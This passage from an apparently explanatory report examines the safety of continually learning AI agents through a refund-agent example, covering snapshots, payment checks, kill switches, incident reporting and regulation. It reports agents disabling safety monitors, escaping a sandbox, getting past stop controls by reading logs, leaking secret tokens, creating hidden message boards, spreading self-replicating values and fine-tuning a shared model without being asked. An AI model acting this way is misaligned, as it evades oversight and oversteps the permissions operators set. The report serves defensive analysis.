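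*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) found a similar problem in six unlearned models. Access to memory improved answers about the supposedly forgotten material in five of them. Snapshots therefore have to cover the whole learned state at the same moment. If the developer restores the weights from day 9 but keeps the notes from day 40, the agent will keep skipping lookups, and the next round of training will copy the habit back into the weights.

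### How far a bad lesson spreads

A bad lesson in one shop's notes or adapter affects only that shop, while one in shared weights or a shared memory store affects every shop that uses them. Suppose 1,000 shops each receive 800 refund requests a day and nobody notices the bad lesson for thirty days. It would affect 24,000 requests if it were confined to one shop and 24 million if all the shops shared it.

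But agents with private storage can still learn the same lesson separately. If 200 of the 1,000 agents learned the habit, the developer would have to remove it 200 times instead of once. A shared fault is also easier to notice, because many shops can report it at once.

The refund lesson spreads only because software copies it. An agent with a motive to spread its values would be more worrying. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* uses the term "memetic spread" for goals and values passing between copies of a model. At present this mostly happens through people. The post cites Adele Lopez, who describes chatbot personas that encourage users to post text that others can use to call up the same persona. Agents that share a memory or weight updates could influence one another directly. Coding agents that work from the same file of standing notes are an early, harmless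 example.

The post summarises an argument by Alex Mallen. If one copy of an AI wants influence over the long term, it has a reason to make future copies want the same thing. Values of this kind are therefore more likely to spread than values that give an agent no such reason, and Mallen argues that most of them are dangerous. A small advantage could matter. If $x_t$ is the share of stored notes that carry such a value after $t$ weeks, and those notes get copied at a rate $s$ higher than others, then

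$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t} = \frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\,(1+s)^t.$$

If one note in a thousand carried the value and those notes had a 10% weekly advantage, they would make up half the store in about 73 weeks. To stop the growth, the developer would have to find and delete more than 9% of them each week. These figures are invented, and evidence for the argument is thin. The post's only evidence is that in documented cases where models tried to influence other models' training data, they were playing a persona that valued its own survival or replication.

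Storing such a value as text makes it easier to find but also easier to copy. Aether cites a scenario by the writer Egg Syntax in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and starts new agents with them. It wouldn't need to steal the model's weights, which are much larger and better guarded. Aether still considers unreadable shared memory the greater danger. That seems right as long as the developer controls every memory store, since staff can search for the text and delete it. But once an agent has copied its files to another company's computers, the developer can't remove them by deleting its own copies or restoring a snapshot.

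### Snapshots and staged release

Selective removal works best for text with a complete record of its sources, is practical for adapters, and remains unreliable for shared weights. Snapshots work for all five designs, although each design needs its own way of saving and restoring them. The developer has to keep each snapshot for longer than its slowest check takes. If that check is the shop's stock count every three months, the developer needs more than 90 days of snapshots. Storing 90 daily snapshots of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 1.3 terabytes.

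Old snapshots also preserve data that customers have asked the shop to erase. If the shop deletes a customer's address on day 20, restoring the notes from day 9 brings it back. Ameur and colleagues solve this for notes by encrypting each one with a key that depends on the keys of its sources. Destroying one source's key makes every note derived from it unreadable, including the copies in backups. Their method doesn't cover model weights.

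Staged release limits how many customers a bad lesson reaches before the developer removes it. The developer gives new weights to 1% of shops, or uses a new note, summary or adapter in 1% of conversations, and compares the results with those from the rest. The developer can't stage test-time training within a session, but can stage the reuse of saved fast weights in later sessions.

In the example of 1,000 shops, a day's trial at 1% covers 8,000 refund requests instead of 800,000. If the update makes the agent skip 5% of lookups, the trial produces about 400 unchecked refunds, which would be clear in the payment logs. A habit that takes weeks to develop, or that shows up only in the stock count, would pass this trial. Longer trials catch more problems but delay every good lesson. A team that releases every five hours would have about five updates waiting after one day.

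## Which safeguards work wherever the lessons are stored?

The refund lesson costs the shop no money until the agent acts on it. Safeguards on actions apply at that point, when the agent asks to pay, send or delete something. They work wherever the lesson is stored, because the request looks the same whether a note or a weight update led to it. Filtering, reading and removing lessons, by contrast, all depend on where the agent keeps them.

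### A payment system that demands the order number

Suppose the agent can't pay anyone directly. It sends a request to the shop's payment software, which looks up the order itself. The software pays only if the order exists, belongs to this customer and hasn't already had a refund, and if the amount is no more than the customer paid. With $z$ for the agent's learned state, the rate of improper refunds is

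$$\Pr[\text{improper refund}] = \Pr[\text{improper request}\mid z]\;\times\;\Pr[\text{approved}\mid\text{improper request}, z].$$

The agent's learning determines the first factor. If the software never approves an improper request, the second factor is zero for every $z$, so the product is zero under all five designs.

A software check helps a great deal even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose 100 people a day ask for refunds they aren't entitled to. The released agent forwards 2 of these requests to the software, and the agent with the bad habit forwards 80. If the software wrongly approves one in a thousand, the agent with the bad habit causes one improper refund every 12 or 13 days on average, instead of the 80 a day it would cause without the check.

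The software has to check the order against its own records. If it only required the agent to fill in a number, the agent could copy one from the customer's history and carry on as before.

An instruction to the agent is a much weaker safeguard than a limit enforced by software. In Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, a programmer describes a coding agent that sent code to a shared repository without asking. The programmer then wrote a rule against this, in capitals, in a file the agent read at the start of every session, and the agent did it again. The limits enforced by software held. This is one anecdote. Still, a learning agent is probably more likely to break such a rule, because its context also contains its own notes about satisfied customers.

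### Permissions, isolation and approval

The shop can also limit the damage from habits nobody has thought of. If the payment software allows at most $c$ dollars per refund and $n$ refunds a day without a person's approval, and the shop takes $T$ days to notice a problem, the loss from unapproved refunds is at most

$$L \le c\,n\,T.$$

If the agent can refund at most \$50 at a time and make at most 40 refunds a day, it can refund no more than \$60,000 in 30 days. The shop can choose this maximum in advance, and it holds whatever the agent has learned.

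Permissions work best when they are as narrow as the task. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not place an order.

An isolated environment restricts what the agent can reach, but any route left open for legitimate work is a weak point. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test had no internet access but could download software through an internal server, and they got out through a flaw in that server, according to The National Law Review's *AI Models Were Asked To Solve The Test* (2026). A support agent needs several such routes because it has to talk to strangers and use the payment software.

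Human approval is practical only for consequential actions. Reviewing 800 refund requests a day at two minutes each would take about 27 hours. If 5% of them exceed \$100, reviewing only those would take 80 minutes. The reviewer should see the order record itself, because an agent that skips lookups may still write a convincing summary. Software should also decide which requests need approval, because the agent may have learned to stop asking, as agents did in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

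### A switch that stops learning

A developer who suspects that an agent has learned a bad lesson may want to stop it from learning more while it keeps serving customers. Every design allows this, but engineers have to implement it differently for each.

| Design | What the switch has to stop | What still affects the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Online fine-tuning | Training and the release of new weights | Weights already in use |
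| Per-user adapter | Retraining on that customer's conversations | The current adapter |
| Test-time training | Saving fast weights between inputs, or all updates | Updates within an input, unless those stop too |
| Retrieval memory | Writing to the store and rebuilding the index | Notes already stored |
| Long context | Carrying new text into the next job | The old record and the current job |

The switch doesn't remove the refund lesson, so the developer also has to restore a snapshot or rely on the payment check. With test-time training, stopping all updates would make the agent more forgetful.

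Learning can also continue after the switch appears to have worked. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, another opinion piece, describes a hypothetical logistics system whose main screen confirms a stop order while a second agent, working on its behalf, keeps changing shipments. The piece calls for proof, confirmed by independent records, that a stop order reaches every delegated process. At the shop, the process that keeps running might be a nightly program that summarises notes, or a training job already in the queue. The developer can check by computing a digital fingerprint of the weights, adapters and notes when the switch takes effect, and again a day later. If any fingerprint has changed, some process is still writing to them. With fast weights or a long context, the developer compares the starting states of two new jobs.

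Stopping an agent can be quick once somebody notices a problem, but noticing can take much longer. The same piece reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ended a set of test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that models had misbehaved on OpenAI's servers for two months before they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent with a new release every five hours would go through almost 290 versions in that time.

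### Reporting what went wrong

Incident reports let other developers look for the same fault. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that define a "control incident". Eurasia Review summarises the term as a significant action that a highly capable agent takes without instruction and that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight. The practices mainly concern training and evaluation, so an ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside them. The report contents proposed in the article would still suit the shop: the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained the problem and what effects followed.

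For a learning agent, the report also needs to include the learned state at the time, or at least an identifier for a saved snapshot. Current reports often lack simpler details. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes 59 public incidents collected by the company Manifold Security. The median delay between the first action and disclosure was 70 days, and only 12% of the incidents included the exact model and version. If the agent had kept learning, the model and version wouldn't be enough to identify the agent that failed.

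The shop should also record near misses. If the payment software normally refuses 2 requests a day and starts refusing 80, the shop has lost almost nothing, and it has early evidence of the habit and can retest the agent.

### Checks fitted to the released agent

The payment check compares a request with an order record, so it doesn't go out of date when the agent changes. Many other checks look for departures from how the agent behaved at release. These can run under any design, but learning can make them less accurate. Pacchiardi and colleagues raise this problem about monitors calibrated before release.

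Suppose the released agent grants 30% of 800 refund requests a day, an average of 240 with a standard deviation of about 13, and the shop sets an alarm for any day above 279. If the agent gets better at recognising valid claims and correctly grants 35%, the average rises to 280 and the alarm goes off on about half of all days. But an agent that has learned to calm customers by sending free replacement kettles might never set off the alarm, because replacements aren't refunds, and the payment software wouldn't stop the kettles either. The shop should therefore put an order check on everything the agent can give away, including replacements, discount codes and store credit, even if the released agent never misused them.

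Pacchiardi and colleagues still see a role for filters on features that learning doesn't affect, such as toxic language. They are more doubtful about shielding, a reinforcement learning technique in which software blocks any action that breaks a formal specification, because the formalism it needs doesn't transfer cleanly to general-purpose models. A refund is an easier case because the shop can state the rule exactly and already keeps the records needed to apply it, whereas no comparable record exists for "don't give misleading advice".

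### What an agent learns from a refusal

An agent that sees its requests refused can learn which ones get through. This changes the earlier calculation, which assumed that the software wrongly approves one improper request in a thousand. Suppose all of those mistakes involve gift orders, which carry no customer name. They make up 0.5% of improper requests, and the software wrongly approves 20% of them:

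$$0.005 \times 0.20 = 0.001.$$

If the agent learns that refunds succeed when it files them as gifts, the check's failure rate rises from 0.1% towards 20%. At 20%, 16 of 80 improper requests a day would succeed. The developer of a learning agent should therefore judge a check by its failure rate in the worst category as well as by its average rate.

*AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests by the security lab Irregular that suggest this can happen quickly. A control ended a run whenever an agent read a marked file, and a log, which served as a simple retrieval memory, let later agents see why earlier runs had ended. Two leading models got past the control on their third run, and two open-weight models on their 16th and 21st. Irregular concluded that for an agent able to read logs, "a control is a source of information". The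 lab chose capable models with few safeguards, and the control left the restricted data within their reach, so the tests don't show how easily a support agent would get past a check on payments.

The developer can keep detailed records of refusals where the agent can't read them, but the agent will still learn that a refund failed. A useful reply to a blocked request might be "look up the order, then try again", which points the agent towards the right habit. ETN's Finnish article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports a related test by the security company Check Point. Offering agents a safe alternative stopped attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions, and the agents finished almost as many tasks as they did without any safeguard. This was the company's own experiment, and it doesn't show what agents would learn from such replies over months.

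### Who can change the model

A developer may design an agent to run with fixed weights and still give it enough access to change them. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) tested this with two copies of one open-weights model. One ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain English into an invented query language called kelp, and at first it got none of the test queries right.

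The model was Alibaba's Qwen, according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers to kelp queries and asked it to make sure the application handled them. The agent had full shell access, which let it run commands on the machine, and it could reach the application's code, the model's weights, and tools for training and deploying a new model. Although nobody had mentioned training, the agent decided that the shared model was the problem, fine-tuned it and replaced it. Future copies of the agent would therefore run on the new model too.

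Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. Irregular calls completion of the full update "less reliable", so agents often propose more than they can carry out.

The update also had effects beyond the repair. TechRadar reports that the researchers had planted six invented secrets in the training material, and the updated model could reproduce three of them: an access key, an email address and a home address. In another test, the model stopped refusing something the researchers had trained it to refuse. These changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model.

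The agent's permissions determined whether the weights changed, regardless of the developer's intended design. The shop could choose retrieval memory because staff can read the notes, then ask its agent to fix its own mistakes on a server where the agent can replace the model. If the agent did this by fine-tuning the model, the shop would have online fine-tuning without an admission filter, an update log or a snapshot.

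Irregular wants controls on whether an agent may modify a model and on how people evaluate and approve the result. Training and deploying models may each be legitimate engineering work, but separate permission for each doesn't mean the agent may combine them. The shop could let an agent train a candidate model in a separate environment and have other software deploy it only after it passes the refund test and a person approves it.

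One experiment suggests that developers should restrict write access to a model's weights as well as access to training programs. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes work by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors in which a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights directly, with training tools switched off. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The researchers had set it this task, so the result doesn't show that it would choose to edit its weights unprompted. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and nobody appears to have replicated the work. Fan, Liu and colleagues ask for a person to approve every model that an AI produces by modifying itself.

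Safeguards need the same protection. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two agents on internal coding jobs had disabled or removed monitoring, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. A payment check is an outside check only if the agent can't edit the payment software or the order records.

### Memory that nobody designed

Agents can also create a shared store outside their official memory. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* cites an investigation by the AI-agent research nonprofit METR and OpenAI's own report on agents that turned an internal software registry into an unauthorised message board. OpenAI later found that some agents had used public wiki pages in the same way.

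Messages from other agents can change what an agent does. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes an AE Studio experiment in which coding agents could join a forum of 24 other agents that held the solution to their task, but only if they handed over a secret token. Their instructions said not to share the token, but they leaked it in 15% of runs, compared with 2% on ordinary forums. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every such request in 50 trials, so the risk varies greatly between models. The experiment tested a trade within a single task, so it doesn't show whether a lesson would last.

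A developer can look for possible stores without running the agents. If $W_i$ is the set of places where agent $i$ can write and $R_j$ the set that agent $j$ can read, a lesson can pass from one to the other whenever

$$W_i \cap R_j \ne \varnothing.$$

With $i = j$, the same test finds places where an agent could leave notes for itself. For the shop's agent, these include customer records, comments on support tickets and perhaps a shared calendar. A comment such as "refund straight away, dislikes questions" could bring the habit back even after the developer has cleared the official notes and restored the weights. The developer should also include any places where other software copies the text.

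The agent has to read and update the shop's customer records, so the shop can't close them to it. The shop can replace free-text comments with fixed choices such as "parcel late" or "item damaged", which leave the agent little room to store a lesson. If the agent needs a free-text field, the shop should treat that field as part of the learned state and include it in the filter, the update log and every snapshot.

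## Do laws treat a new memory like a new model?

Several laws require fresh checks or a new report when an AI product changes. Their effect on a learning agent depends on whether they define a change by new weights, new behaviour or a new purpose. The EU's rules for high-risk systems use behaviour and purpose, so a new note in the agent's memory can trigger them. The EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's law on the most powerful models apply to the model, so they probably don't cover lessons stored in notes.

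### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. Before releasing one, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank's guide to the rules, explains that a later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), this is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

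Neither condition mentions weights. The definition of an AI system in the EU AI Act's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) covers a whole "machine-based system", which "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". CERRE's list of changes that could affect compliance includes fine-tuning the model, connecting new data sources and revising the system's instructions. A note that software loads into the model's context works much like a revised instruction, so a bad enough note could count as a substantial modification.

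Article 43(4) and *Recital 128* of the EU AI Act (2024) make an exception for changes from continued learning, which are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. Article 15(4) also requires reducing the risk that a learning system's biased outputs become input for its later operation. The refund agent has such a loop because its unchecked refunds enter the transcripts it learns from, though it is unclear whether a skipped lookup counts as a biased output.

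These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Some cases will be hard to decide. In one of CERRE's examples, a company periodically retrains a recruiting tool on the last twelve months of applications, and the tool's accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, a hospital makes a planned update to a system that scores patients' surgical risk. A different system, which uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds, then works less well although nobody has changed it. Agents that read one another's notes could have the same problem.

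General-purpose agents are harder still, because they usually have no initial assessment to compare against. Suppose the shop's agent starts keeping notes on which employees handle complaints well, and a manager uses them to decide promotions. Evaluating workers is a high-risk use, but nobody deployed the agent for that. CERRE wants official guidance on who is responsible when a system's purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

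### Plans agreed in advance

US medical-device regulation offers a detailed model for approving future changes. A 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a plan for later changes together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts, and the FDA's 2025 edition keeps them:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
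2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing against pass marks set in advance, and releasing the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will control the risks.

The plan can cover changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". According to Healthcare Dive, the manufacturer should also state whether every device will change in the same way or differently between clinics or patients. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that the assessment should consider the changes together as well as one at a time.

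A manufacturer that follows the plan can release each update without a new application. It will probably need fresh authorisation before releasing a change that is outside the plan, or one that is in the plan but fails its tests. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA may seize it. A company seeking clearance for a device because it is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, as it was before any changes under the plan. This limits slow drift across products.

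For the shop's agent, a plan might permit new product facts, new wording and better judgement about when to call a manager. After each update, the agent would have to handle 3,000 refund conversations without skipping a lookup, and the developer would discard any update that failed. This approach suits a shared model with a new release every few hours, and also notes if software holds them back until they pass. It suits test-time training only if the test includes reading a long text, and it would be expensive for a million separately learning agents.

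A device manufacturer can also list its changes, whereas much of the appeal of continual learning is that the agent can learn things nobody could have listed. A developer might therefore write a broad description, such as "the agent will improve its handling of refunds from customer feedback", but that also describes how the agent learned to skip lookups. CERRE points out that providers in the EU have a similar choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. An agent's developer would do better to declare what must stay the same, beginning with the lookup. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that their certified region of safe weights could serve as evidence for regulators. Such a region would set this kind of limit on changes to the weights, but it doesn't cover the agent's notes.

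Testing an update on a few customers may also have legal consequences. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. CERRE says that comparing two versions within a live service could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. For a high-risk agent, releasing an update to 1% of users could therefore require a new assessment.

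### Rules that apply to the model

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

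Learning during deployment would rarely reach that threshold. Under the earlier assumptions, one release of a model with 7 billion weights takes $4.2\times10^{19}$ operations. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, it took $6.3\times10^{23}$ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, $2.1\times10^{23}$. A company that retrained the model every five hours would need 5,000 releases, or almost three years, to reach it, even if regulators counted all the releases together. An adapter trained on 5,000 of one shop's conversations would use about 1/500,000 of the threshold. Writing notes would never count toward it because it involves no training.

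The agent could pick up the refund habit in the first of those 5,000 releases, because computing power measures the amount of training and is a poor guide to what the model learned. An opinion piece in Mint makes a related criticism, that small models that keep training could become far more capable than their size suggests while staying below every threshold. It cites an MIT experiment in which a model with a billion weights went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70% after it trained on notes it had written. The experiment shows that a little training can change a model's abilities a lot, though it doesn't show that the model became dangerous.

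Under the guidelines, a model that its original provider retrains is still the same model, even if it gets new weights every five hours. The provider does have to keep the model's documentation up to date.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to ZwillGen. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), these developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so online fine-tuning could bring a model under the law. A model that used $9.5\times10^{25}$ operations before release and $10^{22}$ more in each five-hour update would reach the threshold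 after 500 updates, or about 104 days. Developers outside the law today may later come under it, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified. Accumulated memory probably doesn't count, since adding notes to a separate store without changing the weights doesn't modify the model in the ordinary sense. A developer could still choose to include it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also aimed at frontier developers rather than at businesses that use their models.

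Companies' own definitions have sometimes been broader. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Better memory might have counted towards the second condition. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covered significant new features that made earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applicable. Adding memory to a product could qualify, but it is less clear that a gradual increase in what it stores would. Both frameworks mainly addressed severe harms, such as help with biological weapons.

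### The refund agent under each rule

Almost none of these rules cover the refund agent. Handling refunds isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the agent's purpose doesn't change when it stops checking orders. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by harms such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over \$1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and the shop's losses would be far smaller.

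The rules on high-risk systems and medical devices matter more when agents doing other work develop similar habits. An agent that screens job applicants might stop verifying diplomas, or a medical agent might stop checking for drug interactions.

| Rule | The agent learned the habit from notes | The agent learned the habit through weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, refund agent | Not covered | Not covered |
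| EU high-risk rules, recruiting agent | New assessment if the habit was unplanned and affects compliance | The same |
| EU rules for modified general-purpose models | No training, so no trigger | Only if retraining exceeds about a third of the original computing power |
| California's SB 53 | Probably no new report | New report if a frontier developer considers its model substantially modified |
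| FDA rules, medical agent | New application if the change is outside the plan and could significantly affect safety | The same |

Liability rules can avoid the question of what counts as a changed system because they start from the harm. The Mint piece proposes that whoever deploys a continually learning model be strictly liable for the damage it does, whatever precautions they took. Developers would be responsible for guardrails that survive further learning, but not for what users later teach the model, much as an electricity company's responsibility ends at the meter. A shop under such a rule would have good reason to prefer notes, which its staff can read. With weight updates, the shop would be liable for damage caused by changes it can't inspect, made by a learning method the developer chose.

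### Triggers based on behaviour

A behavioural trigger would require a new assessment when an agent's conduct moves outside stated limits, for example if it skips more than 1% of lookups on a fixed test. Harmless updates would not require one. The trigger would apply to changes in notes and weights alike, so a developer could not avoid an assessment by storing a lesson in a note instead of the weights.

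Once a model learns continuously, version numbers are a poor substitute for a limit on behaviour, which applies without anyone having to decide when the model has become a new version. In a post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez asks whether that happens after a million interactions or after ten million, and finds no natural boundary.

The main objection is that behaviour is harder to verify than weights. An auditor can compare the digital fingerprints of two sets of weights in minutes and get a definite answer, whereas measuring behaviour takes thousands of trials and gives an estimate. With 3,000 trials and a true rate near 1%, the margin of error is about 0.36 percentage points either way, so an agent that skipped 1.2% of lookups in the test could be on either side of the limit. A company facing an expensive reassessment would have a strong reason to dispute the result.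 The parties would also have to agree on the test questions. Barez warns that a model might learn to recognise the formal style of an evaluation and behave more carefully during it.

A workable rule could use both kinds of evidence. A changed fingerprint, whether of the weights or the note store, would show that the agent had learned something, and the developer would then have to run the agreed test. The result would determine whether the agent needed a new assessment. Because a busy note store changes hundreds of times a day, the test would have to run on a schedule. CERRE suggests a similar periodic check for the EU, to see whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. It also wants routine updates to stay outside the regime so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed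 to the paper's series. They would benefit from that leniency, but the periodic check would also burden them. For the refund agent, the check would have to compare current behaviour with that of the first release.

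## How should effort be divided while the design is unknown?

A safety team can't build filters, tracing methods and removal methods for all five designs before developers choose among them. What it should build first depends on which design it expects them to choose and whether its own work could influence that choice.

### Will notes be enough?

Aether wants agents to learn mainly through readable text. In its preferred design, the agent uses an explicit command to write each memory and reasons in words when it uses one, and people can edit or undo anything it has stored. Coding agents that keep lasting notes in files already come close to this. Aether doesn't expect text to hold everything, because some lessons will be more efficient to keep in weights, but it would steer the field towards designs that keep a larger share in text.

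This might happen without any steering. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, and that updating weights from a day's experience usually makes a model forget other things or teaches it very little. Cost is another reason. Providers normally process many users' requests together, which is efficient because the requests all use the same weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that separate weights for each user would prevent this. Even so, it suggests that weight-based learning may be closer than people assume, and predicts that the first products will compute updates offline and share them among many users.

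The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that open-ended learning, in which new concepts build on other new concepts for years, requires changing the weights. He thinks notes can't replace weight updates for this kind of learning, even with better software. He predicts that if a model were trained on data with no trace of linear algebra and then given a linear algebra textbook in its context, it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the book.

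His reason is that a model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, $L$. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A long chain of unfamiliar concepts won't fit into $L$ layers, and because the weights haven't changed, the model has to start again at the next token. A student's brain changes as she reads, so she can build on what she understood last week.

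One commenter replied that the model can write down what it has worked out and read it back, which allows up to $T \times L$ steps in sequence over $T$ tokens. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that its own early layers absorb quickly. Byrnes answers that these explanations are just more textbook material, which the model still has to understand in a single pass. Each token written from a vocabulary of 200,000 also carries at most $\log_2 200{,}000 \approx 17.6$ bits, while the activations at one layer consist of thousands of numbers.

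Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so this disagreement is still about predictions. Even if Byrnes is right, the shop's agent may never need the kind of learning he describes. It can remember the returns policy and which kettles break in the post without learning new concepts. His argument applies much better to an agent that does years of scientific research. Agents for different jobs may therefore end up with different designs.

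Pacchiardi and colleagues would choose between designs by how well evaluators can test them. They hope that learning systems and their tests will develop together. This criterion can conflict with Aether's. An agent that learns from readable notes can still change suddenly, as Shao and colleagues' service agent did. A weight update that shrinks differences between agents might be easier to forecast, even though nobody could read it.

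Many researchers, including Aether, expect a mixture. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) finds that new methods increasingly differ from classical continual learning in several respects at once, including when and where the learning happens. There is strong pressure for agents to keep learning in some form. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi argue in *Position* (2026) that the best deployed reinforcement learning agents never stop adapting, because conditions keep changing after release.

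### What each method learned well

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* provides the most direct comparison. Its eight methods fall into four groups:

- **Prompts.** GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2026), revises the model's standing instructions. ACE edits a playbook of advice.
- **Fine-tuning and distillation.** SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. SDFT and SDPO also learn new material but hold the model close to its earlier self.
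- **Online reinforcement learning.** GRPO samples several answers to each question and rewards the better ones.
- **Context compression.** Cartridges stores compressed text as activations. In-place TTT is a form of test-time training that resets after each input.

The researchers tested these methods on four kinds of change.

| What changed | What worked best | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, three times in a row | Distillation, especially SDFT | Prompts learned quickly, then lost the gains |
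| Facts on Wikipedia | Online reinforcement learning, by a small margin | Prompts learned new facts but lost old ones |
| Weak trends in company filings | SDFT and Cartridges | Prompts and GRPO got worse on later years |
| An email account that the agent itself was altering | Both ACE and SFT helped | Success fell as the chain of tasks grew |

In the first test, Qwen3-8B learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, and then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three subjects.

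The Wikipedia test used facts that had changed between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA reached the highest score on the changed facts, 0.24 out of 1, while its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO improved on the changed facts by 1.6 percentage points on average without losing the unchanged ones. SDFT's score on unchanged facts halved, but this drop disappeared when the researchers removed edits that only changed formatting and gave credit for partly correct answers. In the cleaned version, only SDPO and GRPO scored above the original model, at about 0.22 compared with 0.17. With 50 test questions, that is a difference of two or three facts, so this test gives only weak support for reinforcement learning.

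In the filings task, the model predicted from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. It trained on one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020. SDFT's accuracy on later years climbed to about 62%, but by the end of the sequence the only later year had 50 test filings, which gives a standard error of about seven points. GRPO did badly because a noisy reward can reinforce wrong answers. Customers' ratings are noisy too, so GRPO could have the same problem in the shop.

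The email test used chains of tasks in which each task depended on the one before, such as renaming a label and then applying it. An ACE playbook raised Qwen-32B's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised the smaller Qwen-8B's from zero to 40.0%. The test can't show whether a playbook or fine-tuning works better, because the models differed and the smaller one learned from recordings of a stronger agent instead of its own work.

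No method did best throughout, which is some reason to expect mixtures of methods. But the study mostly used one small model with reasoning switched off, and the paper warns against reading its results as a ranking.

GEPA's loss of old facts also suggests how a safety habit could disappear. The software scored each new prompt only on changed facts, so losing the others didn't lower the score. If the shop scored prompts only by customer ratings, a new prompt could drop the instruction to look up orders and still score well. Staff could at least see that the instruction was missing from the prompt.

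### A worked example

Suppose a team can build one of three tools. In this example, where all figures are invented, the team estimates that text memory has a 0.5 chance of prevailing, weight updates 0.2 and a mixture of the two 0.3. A tool's expected value is $\sum_d p_d v_d$, where $p_d$ is the chance that design $d$ prevails and $v_d$ is the tool's value if it does.

| Tool | Text memory (0.5) | Weights (0.2) | Mixture (0.3) | Expected value | Worst case |
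|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tool | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Memory tool | 8 | 0 | 4 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Weights tool | 0 | 10 | 6 | 3.8 | 0 |

The memory tool is best on average, although the general tool is best in the worst case. Working with any design is therefore not enough reason to prefer a tool, because a specialised tool may do so much more good when it applies that it is worth the risk that it won't.

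The ranking depends on a more precise forecast of the design than anyone can make. If the chance of a mixture stays at 0.3, the memory tool has the highest expected value only while the chance of text memory is above about 0.42, and below that the weights tool does.

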